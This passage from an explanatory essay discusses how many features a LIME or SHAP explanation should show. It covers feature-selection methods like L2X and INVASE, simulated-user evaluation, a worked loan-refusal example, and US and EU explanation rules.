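$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(y\mid x_S)-\lambda\,|S|\bigr]$$

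A feature is worth selecting if it raises the log-probability of the answer by more than λ. LIME doesn't allow this trade-off because its penalty becomes infinite when an explanation exceeds the feature limit.

But λ is hard to choose directly, because few people know how much a feature should improve the log-probability to justify including it. Researchers can instead choose an average number of features and tune λ to reach it. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) does this with INVASE, using λ values of 100, 50, 23, 18.5 and 15.5 to select an average of one, two, three, four and five image patches, respectively. Individual inputs could still have more or fewer patches.

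Training the two networks together causes a more serious problem. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select a single pixel from images of handwritten digits, and its predictor identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the input determines the answer and there are no more possible answers than features, the best strategy under a penalty per feature is to select at most one feature. A short list from such a method may therefore show only that the selector encodes the answer efficiently.

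The same training can also lead the selector to omit a feature that determines which others matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can pick the more informative image and leave out the blood test, because the choice of image already reveals the test's result.

LIME can't encode answers in its choice of features this way, because it fits its surrogate to copies of the input with random deletions, and the black-box model never sees which features LIME selects. Jethani and colleagues use a similar idea in their method REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random subsets of features. However, *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) found that accuracy did not fall when L2X, INVASE or REAL-X selected a smaller share of the features, and interpreted this as a sign that all three were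 encoding answers.

Researchers have continued to work on explanations of variable length. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) presents a method that selects features one at a time and learns a probability of stopping at each step. *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks* (October 2025) still named L2X and INVASE among the four methods that stood out in the field.

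### Testing lengths on readers

None of these rules measures whether a reader can use the list. The direct way to find out is to give different groups explanations of different lengths and score them on the task that matters. If A(K) is the average score with K features, a sensible rule is to take the shortest list within a small margin δ of the best:

$$K_{\text{task}}=\min\bigl\{K:\ A(K)\ge\max_{k}A(k)-\delta\bigr\}$$

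Comparing explanation lengths in a user study takes many participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study needs about 140 people per length for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two lengths. Testing five lengths would take about 700 people. The best-scoring length may have scored highest by chance, so it needs a second test on new people.

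Even then, the result applies only to one task and one kind of reader. In the Sim2Real experiments, two weights were enough to predict a diagnosis but useless for detecting a forbidden measurement.

### Screening with a simulated user

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a way to reduce the number of designs that need testing on people. Their method, SimEvals, trains a machine-learning model to act as the participant:

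1. Define the question that participants will answer, and generate many examples with known answers. Each example contains exactly what a person would see, such as an applicant's details and a LIME explanation.
2. Train the simulated user on some of these examples, as practice rounds would train a person.
3. Measure its accuracy on new examples. Repeat with each explanation design, and take the promising ones to a study with people.

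The researchers tested this on three tasks. For one, predicting a model's output, they compared the simulated user with people in the tabular-data part of Hase and Bansal's 2020 study. For the other two, they ran their own studies with 20 people per design. The table shows the simulated user's accuracy in the version with the most data.

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
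| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the simulated user's results differed greatly between designs, people's results differed in the same direction. Both did better with LIME than SHAP in the second task, and better with SHAP than LIME in the third. Smaller differences did not reliably predict people's results. In the second task, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse with it, though not significantly.

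Chen and colleagues mainly compared explanation methods, but they say SimEvals can also screen a method's settings, which would include K. Their closest test of length was the data-fault task, where they varied how many explained predictions the simulated user saw for each question. With SHAP, the simulated user's accuracy was 63% with one prediction, 84% with ten and 99.8% with 100. For people, they had to combine 1,000 explanations into scatter plots because nobody could have read them one by one.

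A simulated user would have the same bias towards long lists of features. With enough training, it learns to ignore features that add no information, so its accuracy should rise with K or level off. If training examples are scarce, extra features may lower its accuracy, but that drop would reflect the size of the training set, not a limit on human attention.

SimEvals can show that a list is too short for a task, but not that it is too long for a reader. Chen and colleagues say that their simulated user leaves out factors such as cognitive biases, and that its accuracy doesn't measure how useful an explanation is to people. A simulated user also wouldn't get tired, run out of time or overlook a strange apartment layout while studying the coefficients. A researcher can build in a limit, as Nofshin and colleagues did with simulated users who could read only two weights, but the preferred length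 then depends on that limit. SimEvals are most useful for ruling out values of K that give too little information, which leaves fewer to test on people.

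## Who should set the feature budget?

Every rule for choosing K depends on a number that someone has to pick rather than calculate. A fidelity floor needs a share ρ, a penalty per feature needs λ, and a test with readers needs a task and a margin δ. At present, people who have never met the reader often make this choice. For example, a lender that explains its decisions using the *lime* package or KernelSHAP with default settings gets ten features per applicant, because the packages' maintainers chose ten.

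The developer of the explanation, an algorithm, the reader or a regulator could set the feature budget. Each option has a good argument for it and an obvious weakness, and both are easier to judge for a particular decision.

### One refusal and three lists

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a refusal probability of 0.63, and the lender refuses anyone at 0.50 or above. For simple arithmetic, suppose also that the fit using all features matches the model exactly, with a base of 0.12 plus ten weights. The last three columns show who needs to see each weight.

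| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments above 40% of income | +0.17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit history under two years | +0.14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same employer for over five years | −0.10 | | Yes | Yes |
| Savings below one month's spending | +0.09 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large loan for this income | +0.08 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missed payment in March | +0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
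| No overdraft in the past year | −0.05 | | Yes | Yes |
| Two recent credit inquiries | +0.04 | | | Yes |
| Under a year at current address | +0.04 | | | Yes |
| Postcode area | +0.03 | | | Yes |

The applicant wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and what would change the answer. Suppose she made the March payment but it was recorded as missed. The four strongest reasons against her are debt, credit history, savings and loan size, so a list of only those would omit the missed payment, which is the fifth reason and the only one she can disprove. Correcting the record would lower her refusal probability only to 0.56, but correcting it and asking for a smaller loan would lower it to 0.48, and the lender would accept her. Her explanation should therefore include all five reasons, but it can leave out the two features in her favour.

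**The loan officer** has to decide whether to overrule the model, and the favourable features matter for that decision. The officer can see from the application that the applicant has had the same employer for years. If the explanation leaves this out, the officer may assume that the model overlooked it and give her credit for it twice. Seven features have weights of at least 0.05 in absolute value. The explanation can list these and report in one more line that the other three together add 0.11.

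**The auditor** wants to know whether the lender treats some groups worse than others. Postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and here it ranks last of ten features. The other nine account for 98.9% of the squared weight, so if the sampler switches each feature on or off independently with equal probability, even a fidelity floor of 98% would leave postcode out. Yet postcode's weight of 0.03 decides the outcome for anyone whose refusal probability is between 0.50 and 0.53. If 4% of 10,000 applicants from that area fall in this range, the lender has refused 400 people it would have accepted without the postcode effect. The auditor therefore needs the small weights too, for many applicants. Other features could also act as proxies, so the auditor can't safely check postcode alone.

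The lender should take the weights for all three lists from one fit instead of refitting the surrogate for each list. When features are correlated, a refit changes the weights of the features that remain, so the applicant and the officer could see different weights for the same debt.

### The developer

Developers know which features duplicate each other, where the model behaves oddly and how much room there is on the screen. They can also test several explanation lengths before anyone relies on the explanations. If a bank found that its loan officers caught more wrong refusals with seven features than with four, it could show seven. An applicant can't run that test, and a regulator would need the bank's cooperation.

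However, the developer, or the lender paying for the work, may benefit from keeping an awkward feature off the list, and can do this without showing any false numbers. Suppose the developer replaces the debt feature with three: card debt at +0.06, a car loan at +0.06 and other loans at +0.05. The four strongest reasons against the applicant are now her credit history, savings, loan size and missed payment. Debt, her biggest problem, has disappeared from the list, although K is still four and the model hasn't changed. Whoever decides how the features are defined has much of the control over the list, so a rule about K alone doesn't constrain a developer very much.

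Companies sometimes resist explaining their decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it had given her neither meaningful information about the logic of the decision nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The company's defences included trade secrets, according to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC.

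In this case, the company withheld an explanation altogether. That is evidence that lenders and scoring companies can have reasons to disclose less, but not that they trim lists to hide particular features.

### An algorithm

A program can require the same minimum fidelity for every applicant's explanation, including those that would embarrass the lender, and an inspector can rerun it to check. The program can also adjust the feature budget for cases that a developer's tests on typical applicants would miss, such as a refusal with ten small causes and no large one.

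A program that sets the budget can catch an error that a fixed K would miss. With K = 3, LIME's ranking by absolute weight would keep debt, credit history and the long employment. The other seven features add 0.30 to this applicant's refusal probability. If each is present in half the copies, the three-feature surrogate's intercept includes only half of that, and its value for her is 0.63 − 0.15 = 0.48. The lender would then be explaining a refusal with a surrogate that predicts approval. The program could reject any list whose surrogate falls on the opposite side of 0.50 from the model's prediction, whatever its R².

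R² contains no information about what the reader wants to do. An 80% floor gives this applicant five features: debt, credit history, long employment, savings and loan size. One of the five is in her favour, and the mistaken record of a missed payment is left out. A 90% floor adds that record, but the auditor still learns nothing about postcode.

The rule could depend on the explanation's purpose. For applicants, the program could look for the smallest sets of changes that would bring the model's output below 0.50. Lower debt payments alone would bring it to 0.46, and the smaller loan together with the corrected record would also be enough. For auditors, the program could always report features on a watch list. But a person has to decide which changes are realistic for an applicant and which features belong on the watch list. These decisions affect the explanation more than the choice between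 a floor of 80% and one of 85%, so automating the calculation leaves most of the original question unanswered.

### The reader

Readers know what they need an explanation for, and the amount of detail they want can vary by case. A loan officer may want three bars for a routine case and all ten for a disputed one, and a fixed K can't provide both. The screen can instead start with a short version and offer the rest on request, which designers call progressive disclosure. This requires no further model runs if the software has already calculated a fit with all the features.

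Springer and Whittaker (2019), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied people using a program that estimated the emotion in their writing. People expected a version with detailed feedback, updated as they wrote, to perform better than one that gave only an overall verdict, but they no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the detail distracted them and undermined the rules of thumb they had formed about the program. Springer and Whittaker concluded that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, with more detail later.

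That is a reasonable argument for starting with a short explanation, but part of the benefit came from hiding the program's possible errors. A refused applicant needs to see the program's odd judgements, even if someone getting used to a writing tool may be better off not seeing each one.

Readers can also choose which features they see instead of how many. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes MUSE, a method that lets a user name features of interest, such as smoking and exercise in a medical model, and produces short sets of if–then rules organised around them. This suits someone with a specific suspicion. For example, an applicant could ask whether her postcode counted and see its weight, +0.03, which she would otherwise find only at the bottom of a ten-item list.

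A LIME version of this would have to take the chosen features' weights from the surrogate fitted to all features. If the surrogate were refitted to the chosen features alone, postcode could act as a proxy for the omitted features and appear to matter much more than it does.

Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. For example, Lai and colleagues tested selected explanations that seemed more useful to people but did not clearly improve their decisions. If a lender let applicants vote on the length of their explanations, the winning length might help few of them contest a refusal.

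The main objection to reader control is that readers can't ask for something they don't know is missing. Our applicant sees four plausible reasons and has no cause to press "show more". A line below the list, such as "Four other factors counted against you, adding 0.18 in total", could prompt her to look, since that total is more than the contribution from her debt, the largest reason shown. Even then, she needs time to look and some idea of what a wrong entry would look like. She can also choose only among the options the lender puts on the screen.

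### A regulator

An applicant has little power to make a lender give a longer explanation, and few people would go to court over a phone contract at €10 a month. A regulator can require the same minimum number of features for everyone, including people who would never complain.

The same number of reasons, though, can explain much more of one decision than another. In the previous section, the ten features added a total of 0.70 for each of the two loan applicants. Two lenders could follow the same rule and give four reasons each, but those reasons would account for 0.58 of the total if two causes dominated and only 0.34 if the causes were nearly equal.

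Existing US rules give a number for the length of an explanation, while EU rules describe what the explanation should achieve.

| Rule | What the person must receive | Number of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, with its official commentary | The principal reasons for a credit refusal | None required, but more than four are unlikely to help |
| US rules on credit-score disclosures | The key factors that lowered the score | At most four, or five if one is the number of credit inquiries |
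| EU GDPR, as interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case | Which personal data the company used, and how | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | None |

### Rules that name a number

Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its commentary, as quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, says that the regulation requires no specific number of reasons, but that giving an applicant more than four is "not likely to be helpful". Many lenders apparently treat four as a maximum. The contributor who posted the quotation objects to that reading because nothing in the quoted text forbids a fifth reason.

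A lender who stops at four because of the commentary hides the error from the applicant with the wrong payment record, even though the text allows the lender to show it. The comment gives no evidence for choosing four. It is also a judgement about what helps applicants, so it doesn't justify limiting what a loan officer or auditor sees.

The rule for credit scores is a real cap. According to RegAlert, a site that summarises banking regulations, a lender that refuses someone because of a consumer report must disclose all the key factors that hurt the credit score, up to four, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. If the ten weights above made up a credit score, only the two inquiries (+0.04) could take fifth place, and the missed payment (+0.07) would be left out despite its larger weight.

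Both rules can apply to the same refusal. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that the notice must give the lender's reasons and, if the lender used a credit score, the key factors that lowered it. The applicant may therefore get two short lists, one explaining the lender's decision and the other explaining her credit score. Making either list longer wouldn't tell her how much the score contributed to the decision.

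These numbers have practical advantages. A lender knows how to comply, an examiner can count the reasons, and an applicant can read them in a minute. But a maximum protects readers only from too much information. A lender can satisfy both numbers with reasons that don't account for most of the refusal, and can split an awkward feature into pieces so that it drops off the list. Regulation B's general duty to give the principal reasons offers some protection against such splitting, because a lender who split the debt into three features to hide it would have trouble arguing that it wasn't a principal reason.

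### Rules that ask for clarity

The Court of Justice ruled on the Austrian customer's case, C-203/22, in February 2025. It held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't concise or intelligible. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* adds that describing every step fails for the same reason. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

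A four-feature LIME explanation would be concise, but it might still fall short because it shows which data mattered most, whereas the Court's test is which data the company used. Our applicant's lender also used her payment record and postcode. The lender could list all the data it used without weights, next to a short list with weights.

The phrase "actually applied" also poses a difficulty, because a surrogate only imitates the lender's procedure and can do so badly. If its R² is 0.40, its weights largely fail to describe what the model does, however clearly the lender presents them. The Court didn't discuss surrogates or fidelity in its press release, so applying the phrase to them is an inference from its wording. If a court accepted that inference, a lender relying on LIME would have to meet a minimum fidelity as well as a standard of clarity.

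The Court's suggestion about different data also fits the applicant's purpose better than a ranking by weight. The lender can correct the March payment, reduce the loan, rerun the actual model and report the result, which doesn't depend on the surrogate's accuracy.

The Court chose a procedure for trade secrets instead of a blanket exception. The company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This suits the different roles of applicant and auditor, because an official can inspect all ten weights even if the applicant receives only five.

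BEUC argues that an explanation has to be detailed enough for people to use their other rights. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who wrote in 2019 that someone with a right to correction needs to see errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used. On this view, the number of features to show depends on which right a person is trying to exercise. Someone correcting an error may need a list that goes only as far as the fifth feature, while someone checking for discrimination may need one that goes to the tenth.

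BEUC would go further and have explanations help people recognise other breaches, such as a lack of human oversight or poor validation of the system. No number of feature weights would reveal these; for example, nobody could tell from all ten whether a loan officer looked at the refusal.

A clarity standard is weak because it lets the company decide what is clear until somebody challenges it. The Austrian customer won a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the court enforcing it still had to ask the Court of Justice what the company must provide. BEUC has asked for official guidelines on Article 86 of the AI Act for similar reasons, warning that the right could otherwise become a formality.

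### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems (AI Act Service Desk, text as of 27 July 2026). The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness.

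On the most natural reading of the dates, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. That was the general starting date in the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the same date for Article 86 itself. In July 2026, an amending law postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) moves the start of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't on the list of new dates. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

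The right may still have little effect on lenders for now. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that keeps using a credit model introduced in 2026 might therefore never come under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

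Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. The GDPR can cover a fully automated refusal, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case, so Article 86 would matter most when a loan officer decides using the model's output. The officer's own reasons are then part of the explanation, and a surrogate of the model can't supply them.

### Dividing the decision

If any one of the four makes the whole decision, it will leave a gap that another could fill. A regulator is best placed to decide what people must be able to do with an explanation, because that is a question about rights. It could require that applicants see every negative entry they might be able to dispute, even one that ranks fifth or ninth, and that auditors get the full fit. The opening summary could still normally give four reasons.

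Within those requirements, the developer can choose how many features to show at first by testing different numbers on applicants and officers separately. The lender should have to keep the results and justify how it divided the inputs into features, since splitting the debt feature would otherwise defeat the rule. An algorithm can then check each explanation and add features if the surrogate's fidelity is too low or it predicts the wrong decision. If the surrogate fits poorly even with all the features, the program should withhold it and direct the lender to explain the refusal another way. Readers should control only the features shown beyond this minimum, and the totals for omitted features should be visible from the start.

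The refused applicant would first see a screen showing debt, credit history, savings and loan size. Below these, she would see the missed payment, marked as a record she can dispute, and then the combined effect of the remaining factors for and against her. The officer would see the seven-feature list, and the auditor would see all ten weights for every application.

None of the experiments described above tested this arrangement as a whole. Requiring the explanation to list every disputable entry could produce a long page for someone with a complicated credit file. The lender would also have to store the altered copies and the fitted weights from the day of the decision, because an auditor who reran LIME a year later might get a different list from the one the applicant received.
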